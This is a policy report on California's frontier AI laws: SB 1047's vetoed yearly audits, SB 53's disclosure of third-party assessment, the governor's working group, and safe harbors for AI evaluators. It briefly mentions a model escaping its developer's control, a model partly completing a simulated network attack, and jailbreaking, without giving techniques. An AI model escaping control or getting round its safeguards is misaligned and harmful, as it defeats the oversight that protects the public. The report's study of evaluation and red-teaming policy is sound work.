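# California's Move from Mandated Frontier AI Audits to Disclosure of Third-Party Assessment

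## What it means to audit, assess or disclose the risks of a frontier model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and to state the extent to which outsiders took part in that work. It does not require them to let outsiders check what they publish. An earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some of the disagreement about the two bills is about vocabulary, because lawmakers, companies and researchers do not always mean the same things by "audit" and "third party".

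### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A frontier model ordinarily means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, defines the frontier by performance, including any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition is difficult for legislators to use because nobody can apply it until the model exists.

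SB 53 relies on a cruder measure. The enacted text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the US think tank Third Way, likens this count, known as "compute", to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^26 would take roughly 10,000 such chips a year.

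The 10^26 threshold first appeared in a US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, which can do more damage when someone misuses them or they malfunction. They add that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it knows early whether a rule will apply. A cloud provider can also confirm the figure without learning trade secrets. Finally, they argue that because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms.

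Critics dispute most of this. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that the 10^26 figure was arbitrary and that smaller models with less training can still set the frontier.

Most commercial developers do not disclose their compute, which makes the compute threshold hard for outsiders to apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the working group that Newsom convened around the time of the veto, raises a similar concern, noting that an outsider may need to be able to monitor a developer's computing resources. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, because better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability.

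In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main training run, since later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. By 2026 Brundage and colleagues saw a growing relative role for reinforcement learning, which is a further stage of training, and for the computing a model does while it answers. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. It does not count computing done while the model is in use, so a model that improves by working longer on each answer comes no closer to the threshold.

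Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and generally using more precise measures, such as tests of the model, to choose safeguards. SB 53 largely fits that advice. It also limits its heavier duties to "large frontier developers", those whose corporate groups had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The state must review these definitions annually, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until the end of May 2026.

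### Frameworks and system cards

A frontier AI framework is a document that sets out a developer's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. Companies wrote these documents before any California law required them. Twelve companies had one as of May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025). The developer typically names a capability it considers dangerous, such as expert help in making a biological weapon, describes how it will test for that capability, and commits to safeguards if the model has it.

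SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have the framework and lists ten topics it must cover. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, the decision to release a model, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, the risks of models used inside the company, and the use of third parties. The statute lets each developer decide the substance of its framework but requires the developer to follow it.

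"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

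A framework covers the whole company, while a system card describes one model's capabilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. Large frontier developers must also use the report to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved.

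### Compliance audits and capability evaluations

In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what a law or its own framework requires. Much of the evidence concerns the organization. Homewood and colleagues list organization charts, internal reports, staff interviews and technical records as possible sources, and consider accounting firms, law firms and specialist AI testers as possible reviewers.

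A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The result is important for anyone who defends a network, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic followed its own rules.

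Suppose the only rule in a company's framework is that it must test every model on a simulated network attack before release and, if the attack succeeds, offer the model only to vetted customers. One model takes over the network in the test, and the company restricts access to it. A compliance auditor would find no violation, although the model's capability is alarming. The next model fails at every step of the attack and looks harmless, but the company has broken its rule because staff were short of time and ran the test a week after release.

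Compliance can depend heavily on how a developer's framework is worded. In February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Another test of the model's hacking skill would not resolve this disagreement, because it was about what the framework required.

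Neither kind of check would establish that the rules were good. Homewood and colleagues leave that to a separate adequacy review, in which the reviewer examines whether the framework and its implementation are enough for the risks. The distinction matters for legislation because, if a law required only compliance audits, a company could make its audit easier by promising less.

The word "audit" can refer to more than one of these tasks. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general term, "verification" for confirming a particular claim, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or a company. Their "frontier AI audit" combines verification and evaluation, with deep access to non-public information. Homewood and colleagues associate "audit" with formal checks against legal duties, and call a check against a company's voluntary framework a "review". That last distinction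 matters less in California, where SB 53 made it a legal duty for companies to comply with their own frameworks.

### First-, second- and third-party assessment

The term "third party" can be similarly confusing. Bommasani and colleagues call an assessment first-party if the developer does it, second-party if the developer's contractors do it, and third-party if it is done by people with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the EU, makes the same distinction, so a large accounting firm under contract to the developer is a second party.

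In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe an older convention from other industries, in which a second-party audit is done by a customer or other contractual partner, usually to check the terms of a contract. A nominally independent firm that the audited company engages counts as a third party, even though the company may be paying it.

| Who does the checking | Bommasani and colleagues | Convention in Raji and colleagues |
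|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First-party | First-party |
| An outside firm that the developer hires | Second-party | Third-party, if ostensibly independent |
| A customer, or a firm the customer hires | Not discussed | Second-party |
| A researcher with no contract | Third-party | Not usually called an audit |

In practice, the most important case is the outside firm that the developer hires. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically share non-public information with outsiders under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. SB 53 does not define "third-party evaluator", so a developer's statement that third parties tested its model could mean a paid contractor or an academic with no ties to the company.

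There are good arguments for wanting assessments by outside researchers who have no contract with the developer. Bommasani and colleagues point to these researchers' number, variety and freedom to publish unwelcome findings. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, adds that they can respond quickly to new problems. Raji and colleagues warn that a client's control over publication can distort what the public learns from a hired auditor.

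The drawback is that a researcher without a contract can usually test only what the public can use, and cannot read internal records or examine a model before release. Contractors may see far more, but they are somewhat less independent. *FLARE-AI* treats the three categories as a spectrum of independence, which seems the more useful approach as long as one also considers what each assessor could see.

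### What a law can do about outside checks

SB 1047 would have required outside checks, and Illinois now does. Such a law has to specify who may act as an auditor, what standard the auditor applies, and how often audits take place. It also needs enough competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organizations testing frontier AI for safety employ only a few hundred full-time staff on that work. In July 2025 a California committee proposed adding compliance audits to SB 53, but only from 2030, to give the profession time to grow.

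A law can require developers to disclose outside checks but leave them free to decide whether to have any. SB 53 takes this approach, which costs developers little and does not depend on the supply of auditors. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

A law can also protect the people who assess frontier models. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research on their models, and a researcher who ignores them risks losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for an evaluator safe harbor, or legal protection for outsiders who test a model in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues endorse the idea and compare it to the protections for people who look for security flaws in software. A safe harbor would most help researchers who have no contract with the company, but it would not by itself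 give them access to the company's internal records.

Finally, a law can reward developers that submit to outside checks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its signatories accept independent external evaluation where they can find qualified assessors. In return, according to Brundage and colleagues, they gain a presumption that they conform with the AI Act. Governments could also favor audited companies when buying AI, or reduce penalties for a company that finds a violation through an audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it. People also call this reduction in penalties a "safe harbor", although it protects the company, not the researcher.

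A law can combine these options, for instance by requiring a yearly compliance audit and protecting independent researchers who test the model's capabilities.

### Timeline

- **August 2024:** California's legislature passed SB 1047.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- **17 June 2025:** The governor's working group published its final report.
- **July 2025:** The Assembly added yearly compliance audits from 2030 to SB 53, following the amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for its hearing of 16 July.
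- **September 2025:** The Assembly had removed the audit clause by 5 September, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis for 11 September.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53, as the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 took effect, a date that the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) confirms.
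- **March 2026:** New York amended its RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers.
- **July 2026:** Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits of large frontier developers.

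## The 2024 bill that would have required yearly audits

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator who later wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. That version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and to costly modifications of such models. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

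Earlier drafts of the bill did not require audits. As of early June 2024, it would have set up a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to run an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made auditing mandatory, according to its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a model. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that by July this requirement had become a yearly audit. In August the legislature moved the start date from 2028 to 2026 and dropped the proposed office that would have accredited the auditors.

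The final bill replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, so the auditor could only write a report and could not hold up a release by withholding a certificate.

### What the audit clause required

Section 22603(e) of the bill would have required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire a third-party auditor every year to perform an independent audit. The bill defined neither "third-party auditor" nor "independent". Because the developer would have hired the auditor, the audit would have been a second-party assessment in the working group's terminology.

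The bill would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules by 1 January 2027, and again every year, to protect the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of the audits. The rules would have had to be consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, and from the US AI Safety Institute within it. They would also have needed approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose members could have no financial interest in the companies it regulated.

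The first audits would therefore have begun a year before the rules were due. In the meantime, auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors", which the bill did not describe. The audit clause also mistakenly required auditors to follow rules made under subdivision (d) of the agency's powers, which covers compute thresholds, instead of subdivision (e), which gives the power to make auditing rules.

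The developer had to give the auditor whatever unredacted material the audit required. The auditor then had to write a report with four parts:

- a detailed assessment of what the developer had done to comply;
- any violations the auditor found, with recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority;
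- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer had to publish a redacted copy of this report and send the same copy to the Attorney General. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could request the full report to check whether the redactions were justified, but the public could not, because the bill exempted the full report from California's public records law. The developer had to keep the full report for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

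Finally, the clause prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report.

### What the auditor would have had to judge

The audit would have covered compliance with all of section 22603, which contained most of the developer's duties. Some of these would have been fairly easy to check, such as whether the developer had written a safety and security protocol (SB 53 calls this a frontier AI framework), published a redacted version, reviewed the protocol every year, and reported safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also tried to make the auditor's job easier by requiring a protocol specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed it, and test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests.

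Other duties would have required much more judgment. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place against critical harms. They could not have released a model, or used it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such a harm. An auditor would have had to judge how dangerous the model was to confirm that a developer had complied with this ban.

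Suppose a developer uses multiple-choice questions to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and follows its testing protocol exactly. If the auditor only has to check compliance with the protocol, there is nothing to report. If the auditor also has to check for reasonable care, they must decide whether multiple-choice questions are a good enough test, and perhaps run a better one. SB 1047's audit would therefore have covered both the developer's compliance and the adequacy of its precautions.

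The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. An auditor with only one client would have found the comparison difficult, because it would have seen that client's full records but only the redacted protocols of competitors.

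The audit was also not tied to any release, so a developer could have released a model in February and received the auditor's criticisms in November. The developer would not have had to act on the auditor's recommendations either, as Anthropic (2024) noted in a letter to Governor Newsom that August.

### How enforceable the mandate was

The bill's largest fines applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For these, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for any later one.

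The bill would cover a developer that spends roughly $100 million or more on computing to train a model. At $100 million, a developer that neglects its safeguards could owe up to $10 million if somebody is hurt as a result, or up to $30 million if it has violated the law before. For a $1 billion training run, those maximums rise to $100 million and $300 million. At either level of spending, a developer that doesn't hire an auditor owes nothing under this provision if nothing goes wrong.

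The Attorney General might have argued that a missed audit was itself an imminent threat, but this would have been hard to prove without other evidence that the model was dangerous.

The main remedy for a missed audit seems to have been an injunction, a court order to hire an auditor. The court could also have awarded legal costs and any other relief it considered appropriate. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement about the company's compliance with the section, so an executive whose company had skipped the audit would have had to admit it or sign something false. However, the August amendments removed the penalty of perjury for these statements. A developer willing to wait until the state sued might have lost little by delaying.

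People disagreed at the time about whether the bill would let the state sue before a disaster. *California SB 1047* (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024) argued that the August amendments had greatly weakened the bill, because the Attorney General could now sue only after a model caused harm. Anthropic believed that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred, and was worried about this power. The bill's text supports Anthropic's reading, because it allows a civil action for any violation and applies the condition about harm only to the percentage fines.

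Auditors could be fined even if nobody was hurt, but the penalty clause is poorly drafted. It singles out auditors who violate "paragraph (6)" of the audit clause, but that paragraph requires the developer to publish the report. The legislature probably meant paragraph (7), which prohibits auditors from misrepresenting their findings. The mistake might not have mattered much, because the penalty clause also covers auditors who intentionally or recklessly violate the rest of the audit clause, and knowing misrepresentation is presumably intentional.

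The size of an auditor's fine is unclear for a similar reason. The clause sets a maximum of $50,000 for a first violation of section 22604, but that section covers companies that operate large computing clusters. For auditors, the clause limits fines to $100,000 for "any subsequent violation" and $10 million in total for related violations, but sets no separate limit for a first offense. The legislature may have intended the $50,000 limit to apply to auditors as well.

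Somewhat oddly, an auditor who did the job dishonestly would have risked a fine, while a developer that never hired an auditor would have risked mainly a court order to hire one.

### The arguments about audits in 2024

The Assembly committee that made the audits mandatory opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that these companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The committee argued that the bill was not onerous because its risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If so, an audit would mostly have checked whether developers were following those procedures.

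Anthropic partly agreed. In its August letter, it wrote that many AI companies had safety plans, but that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify that the companies followed them. It also listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable in a fast-moving field. Anthropic thought the audit clause could lead to clear standards and a healthy auditing profession if the state implemented it well. The company believed that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

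Anthropic's main worry about the audits was that the bill combined a "reasonable care" standard with a state agency that could write binding rules for auditors. The agency was supposed to give developers only non-binding guidance about their safety protocols, but if it also controlled how auditors judged those protocols, its guidance might become compulsory in practice. Anthropic feared that poorly designed audits would then neglect the parts of the bill most important for safety.

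The company had made a stronger form of this objection to the whole bill a month earlier. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that AI safety was too young a field for the state to enforce standards before any harm had occurred, because the state might be wrong about what works. As evidence, it said that its senior staff had spent months drafting the company's own framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

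That experience can support either side. An auditor would struggle to apply a document that its own authors found ambiguous, but an outside reader might have found the ambiguities sooner.

In its July letter, Anthropic proposed that developers design and publish their own protocols, and did not mention audits. The state would mainly police whether developers published their protocols, followed them and described them honestly. Developers would share liability if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 later took a similar approach to publication and honesty.

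Others argued that audits would have no established standards to rely on. In a letter to Wiener released by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), US Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that developers did not yet have the standardized evaluations needed to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm. Two weeks later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped", although they welcomed the public reporting added by the August amendments. Two trade groups, the Software and Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, asked for a veto and also wrote that no standards existed for measuring the risks of frontier models (SIIA and CTA, 2024).

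The bill's campaigners replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it asked only for reasonable care, that NIST had published relevant guidance in July 2024, and that leading companies had already promised the White House they would do many of these things. This is a good answer to the claim that developers could not test their models. It is a less convincing defense of the audit clause, because an auditor also needs to know how good the tests must be and what results are acceptable.

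The timetable made this problem worse. The legislature originally gave auditors until 2028, but the final bill gave them less than a year and a half from its passage. The Assembly committee's 2025 proposal for SB 53 allowed much longer, until 2030.

The industry's campaign, however, mainly targeted other parts of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which a coalition of business groups sent to legislators on 23 August, does not mention audits. The coalition objected mostly to making developers liable for what other people did with their models, requiring developers to be able to shut models down, requiring computing companies to identify their customers, and using computing power as a measure of risk. One of its complaints does bear on audits. The coalition asked whether releasing a model could ever count as "reasonable care" if the developer could not rule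 out that somebody would misuse it to cause a critical harm, which is a question auditors would have had to answer every year.

### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities, and to keep pace with the technology.

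Newsom still supported regulation and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers should have to adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also accepted that California might need to regulate alone if Congress did not act.

The message does not mention audits, auditors or any other outside check on developers. It describes the bill as a set of "safeguards and policies" and names the Board of Frontier Models, but does not criticize the board's role in approving the auditing rules.

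Newsom may have disliked the audits anyway. They could be among the "stringent standards" he had in mind, and his demand for evidence resembles the argument that auditors had no good standards to apply. But his clearest complaint was about which models the bill covered, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so the veto message can't explain why SB 53 has no audit requirement. Newsom promised to work with legislators, experts and academics on a better approach, and after the veto he convened the working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

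## What the governor's working group concluded from case studies and public comment

Newsom asked three people to lead the working group: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. The members took part as individual scholars and did not speak for their institutions.

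The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments until 8 April. It received more than 60 comments. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. More than 20 outside experts also reviewed the draft, including Miles Brundage, who later led the 2026 proposal for frontier AI audits.

For the final version in June, Bommasani and colleagues added newer evidence of risk, such as Anthropic's decision in May to put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. They also wrote more about auditors' incentives, discussed whether mandatory disclosure might violate the First Amendment, and sharpened their criticism of compute thresholds.

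### The group's evidence and its limits

The group wanted policy to rest on evidence, broadly defined. It thought the science of testing AI was too immature for anything like the randomized trials often used in medicine, so it relied on historical cases, laws elsewhere, tests of current models and surveys of what developers disclose. One survey, the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, gave major developers an average score of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks.

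The working group's report contains three long historical case studies, on the internet, consumer products (mainly tobacco) and energy, and three short ones, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts. The group looked for moments when a different rule might have changed the outcome, and used newspapers, journal articles and government documents from the time.

Cases like these can show that something is possible, such as a company knowing about a danger and denying it for decades, but not how often it happens or how much a particular law would have helped. The group did not compare industries that had compulsory audits with similar industries that didn't, so its statements about what outside assessment "could have" achieved are informed guesses. Economists have tried to measure the effects of disclosure rules more directly.

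Some commenters objected to the choice of cases. They said AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models, which makes them more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies. Others thought the group had described policy successes and neglected failures. The group wrote that it did not mean to equate the industries' motives, and that it was too early to know whether AI companies' public promises came with real accountability.

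The public comments are weaker evidence than the case studies. The commenters were self-selected, and the working group summarized their views without naming them and usually without saying how many shared a given objection.

### The tobacco and energy cases

By the early 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but one executive wrote that "doubt is our product." In public, the companies paid for statements that emphasized uncertainty, and they supported organizations that would call for more studies.

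The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, the first federal rule required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this mild wording and against stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. Much of what the companies knew emerged only through lawsuits. In 1998, the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

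The energy case is similar. In 1968, a study for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming quite accurately. In 1980, an engineer told an institute task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, the institute published a booklet that played down the risks and misrepresented what prominent scientists thought.

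Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that transparency is necessary but insufficient, because companies can distort public understanding even when good evidence is available, and that independent verification is also needed. They conclude from the energy case that governments should trust an industry's expertise but have third parties verify its claims.

The cases support compulsory publication more clearly than audits. In both, independent scientists reached the right answer without the companies' help. Epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers, and academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's. But the public didn't know that the companies privately agreed with the scientists. A law that made them publish their internal research might have ended the apparent controversy much sooner.

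But a company willing to mislead the public may also publish a misleading summary of its research. Someone would have to compare the summary with the company's internal files to catch this, which is the best argument for audits in either case. Neither case involved an auditor, so we can't tell from them whether an auditor would have found the damaging documents, reported them or persuaded anyone.

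The 1966 warning also shows how little a disclosure law can achieve if the industry helps write it. The companies complied by printing a sentence that left out most of what they knew.

Epidemiologists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but AI researchers cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer cooperates, and they may lose their accounts for testing a released one. AI is therefore harder for outsiders to study than tobacco or the climate was, so the argument for giving them access is stronger than the historical cases alone suggest.

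The other cases have less to do with audits. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had identified the weaknesses years earlier, which the group cites as a reason to act before a technology's design is hard to change. The group also cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belt requirements as regulation that did not ruin an industry. By its account, they relied on government review or fixed technical standards, not private auditors.

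### The argument for third-party assessment

The group starts from the premise that developers can disclose only what they know. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone can't fully understand such a new and complex technology, especially its risks, when people are adopting it so quickly.

The working group argues that third parties have three strengths that developers and their contractors lack. The first is scale, because thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company has on staff or under contract. Outsiders are also more diverse in discipline, institution and background, so they may notice problems that a developer's staff would miss. Finally, they are independent, with no commercial or contractual ties that might discourage them from publishing bad news.

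Finally, the group argues that companies will compete on safety if they have to disclose their safety practices and others can verify them. A company that neglects safety will attract scrutiny, while a careful one can prove its care and perhaps reduce its exposure to lawsuits. The group calls this a "race to the top".

This argument addresses a different problem from the historical cases. The tobacco and oil companies understood the dangers and concealed them, while the group is concerned that AI developers don't understand the dangers well enough. Publishing internal research would help much less with this problem than with concealment. The natural remedy is to let more people test the models.

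The three strengths (scale, diversity and independence) also describe a large group of unaffiliated researchers much better than they describe a single hired auditor, which is what SB 1047 would have required. One auditor adds little scale or diversity and is less independent. The passage is therefore a strong argument for protecting independent researchers but a fairly weak one for the audits in the bill Newsom vetoed.

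Independent researchers may not be enough to produce the race to the top, however. Two developers might both claim that their models refuse to help with cyberattacks and that no employee could steal the model weights. Researchers with ordinary accounts can test the first claim and publish the results, and the worse company may lose some customers. They can't test the second claim without access to the companies' security systems. Companies might then compete on the claims that outsiders can check and neglect the others. The group also offers no data showing that customers or investors would reward the safer company.

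### How companies and the law deter outside testing

Most major models are available to the public, so a researcher can often begin testing with an ordinary account, but the developer may prohibit the tests. The working group quoted and closely followed a policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), when describing this problem. For the remedy, it cited the longer research paper behind the memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Bommasani and Percy Liang, one of the working group's senior advisers, co-wrote that paper, so the group was partly endorsing its own members' idea.

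Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They found that the terms of service for popular AI systems prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, an artist investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarized other people's work, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account. Losing accounts without a refund can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

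Much of the other evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers. Longpre and colleagues admit that this sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to begin their research. They also report that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The rules therefore probably deterred some research, but nobody knows how much.

Two federal laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are also crimes. Longpre and colleagues cite no case of an AI company suing a safety researcher, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to tricking a model. But they note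 that OpenAI had accused the New York Times of hacking when the newspaper tested its model for a copyright lawsuit.

Researchers tried to remove the copyright risk in 2024 by asking for an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024), which recommends an exemption only if the preponderance of the evidence supports it, turned them down. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the problems came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), another official, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research itself. If Perlmutter was right, changing copyright law would not have helped much, because companies could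 still have closed researchers' accounts.

### The evaluator safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections, both of which companies would adopt voluntarily.

Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed published rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any conflicting terms of service. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta's and Anthropic's policies left that judgment to the companies alone.

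Under a technical safe harbor, a company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts. It could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, much as the University of Michigan managed access to Meta's social media data. Or it could let anyone it suspended appeal for an independent review.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, respect privacy, and usually give the company about 90 days to fix a problem before publishing the details.

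The proposal follows a practice in computer security, where many software companies promise not to sue people who look for flaws under agreed rules, and some pay them for what they find. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. By 2024, several AI companies had similar protections, but these mostly covered ordinary security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. They probably didn't protect someone who got a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. OpenAI widened its policy to include research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

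Bommasani and colleagues recommend similar protection for AI evaluators. They also want better ways to share researchers' findings, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. But they do not say whether the protection should come from a statute or company promises, or whether it should prevent account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, interprets the recommendation as a request for policymakers to act.

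California might have been able to require large developers to authorize good-faith testing, which would have made it harder for them to claim that a researcher lacked authorization. It could not have solved the whole problem alone, because a state cannot override federal computer-crime and copyright law.

### Objections to protecting evaluators

The most obvious objection is that malicious users would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct, which a court could examine afterward, and not on who they claimed to be. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose protection.

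This reply is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, because a company has to decide what to do while the person is still using the model. If someone obtains working instructions for a biological weapon, they will still have them after a later ruling that they acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from attackers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor. Approving researchers in advance seems safer for the most dangerous kinds of testing, although it would exclude some of the independent researchers the proposal is meant to help.

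Klyman and colleagues go further and argue that more testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This is probably too strong, because although some adversaries will find some flaws, a published jailbreak also helps people who could not have found it themselves. That is presumably why the proposal includes a waiting period.

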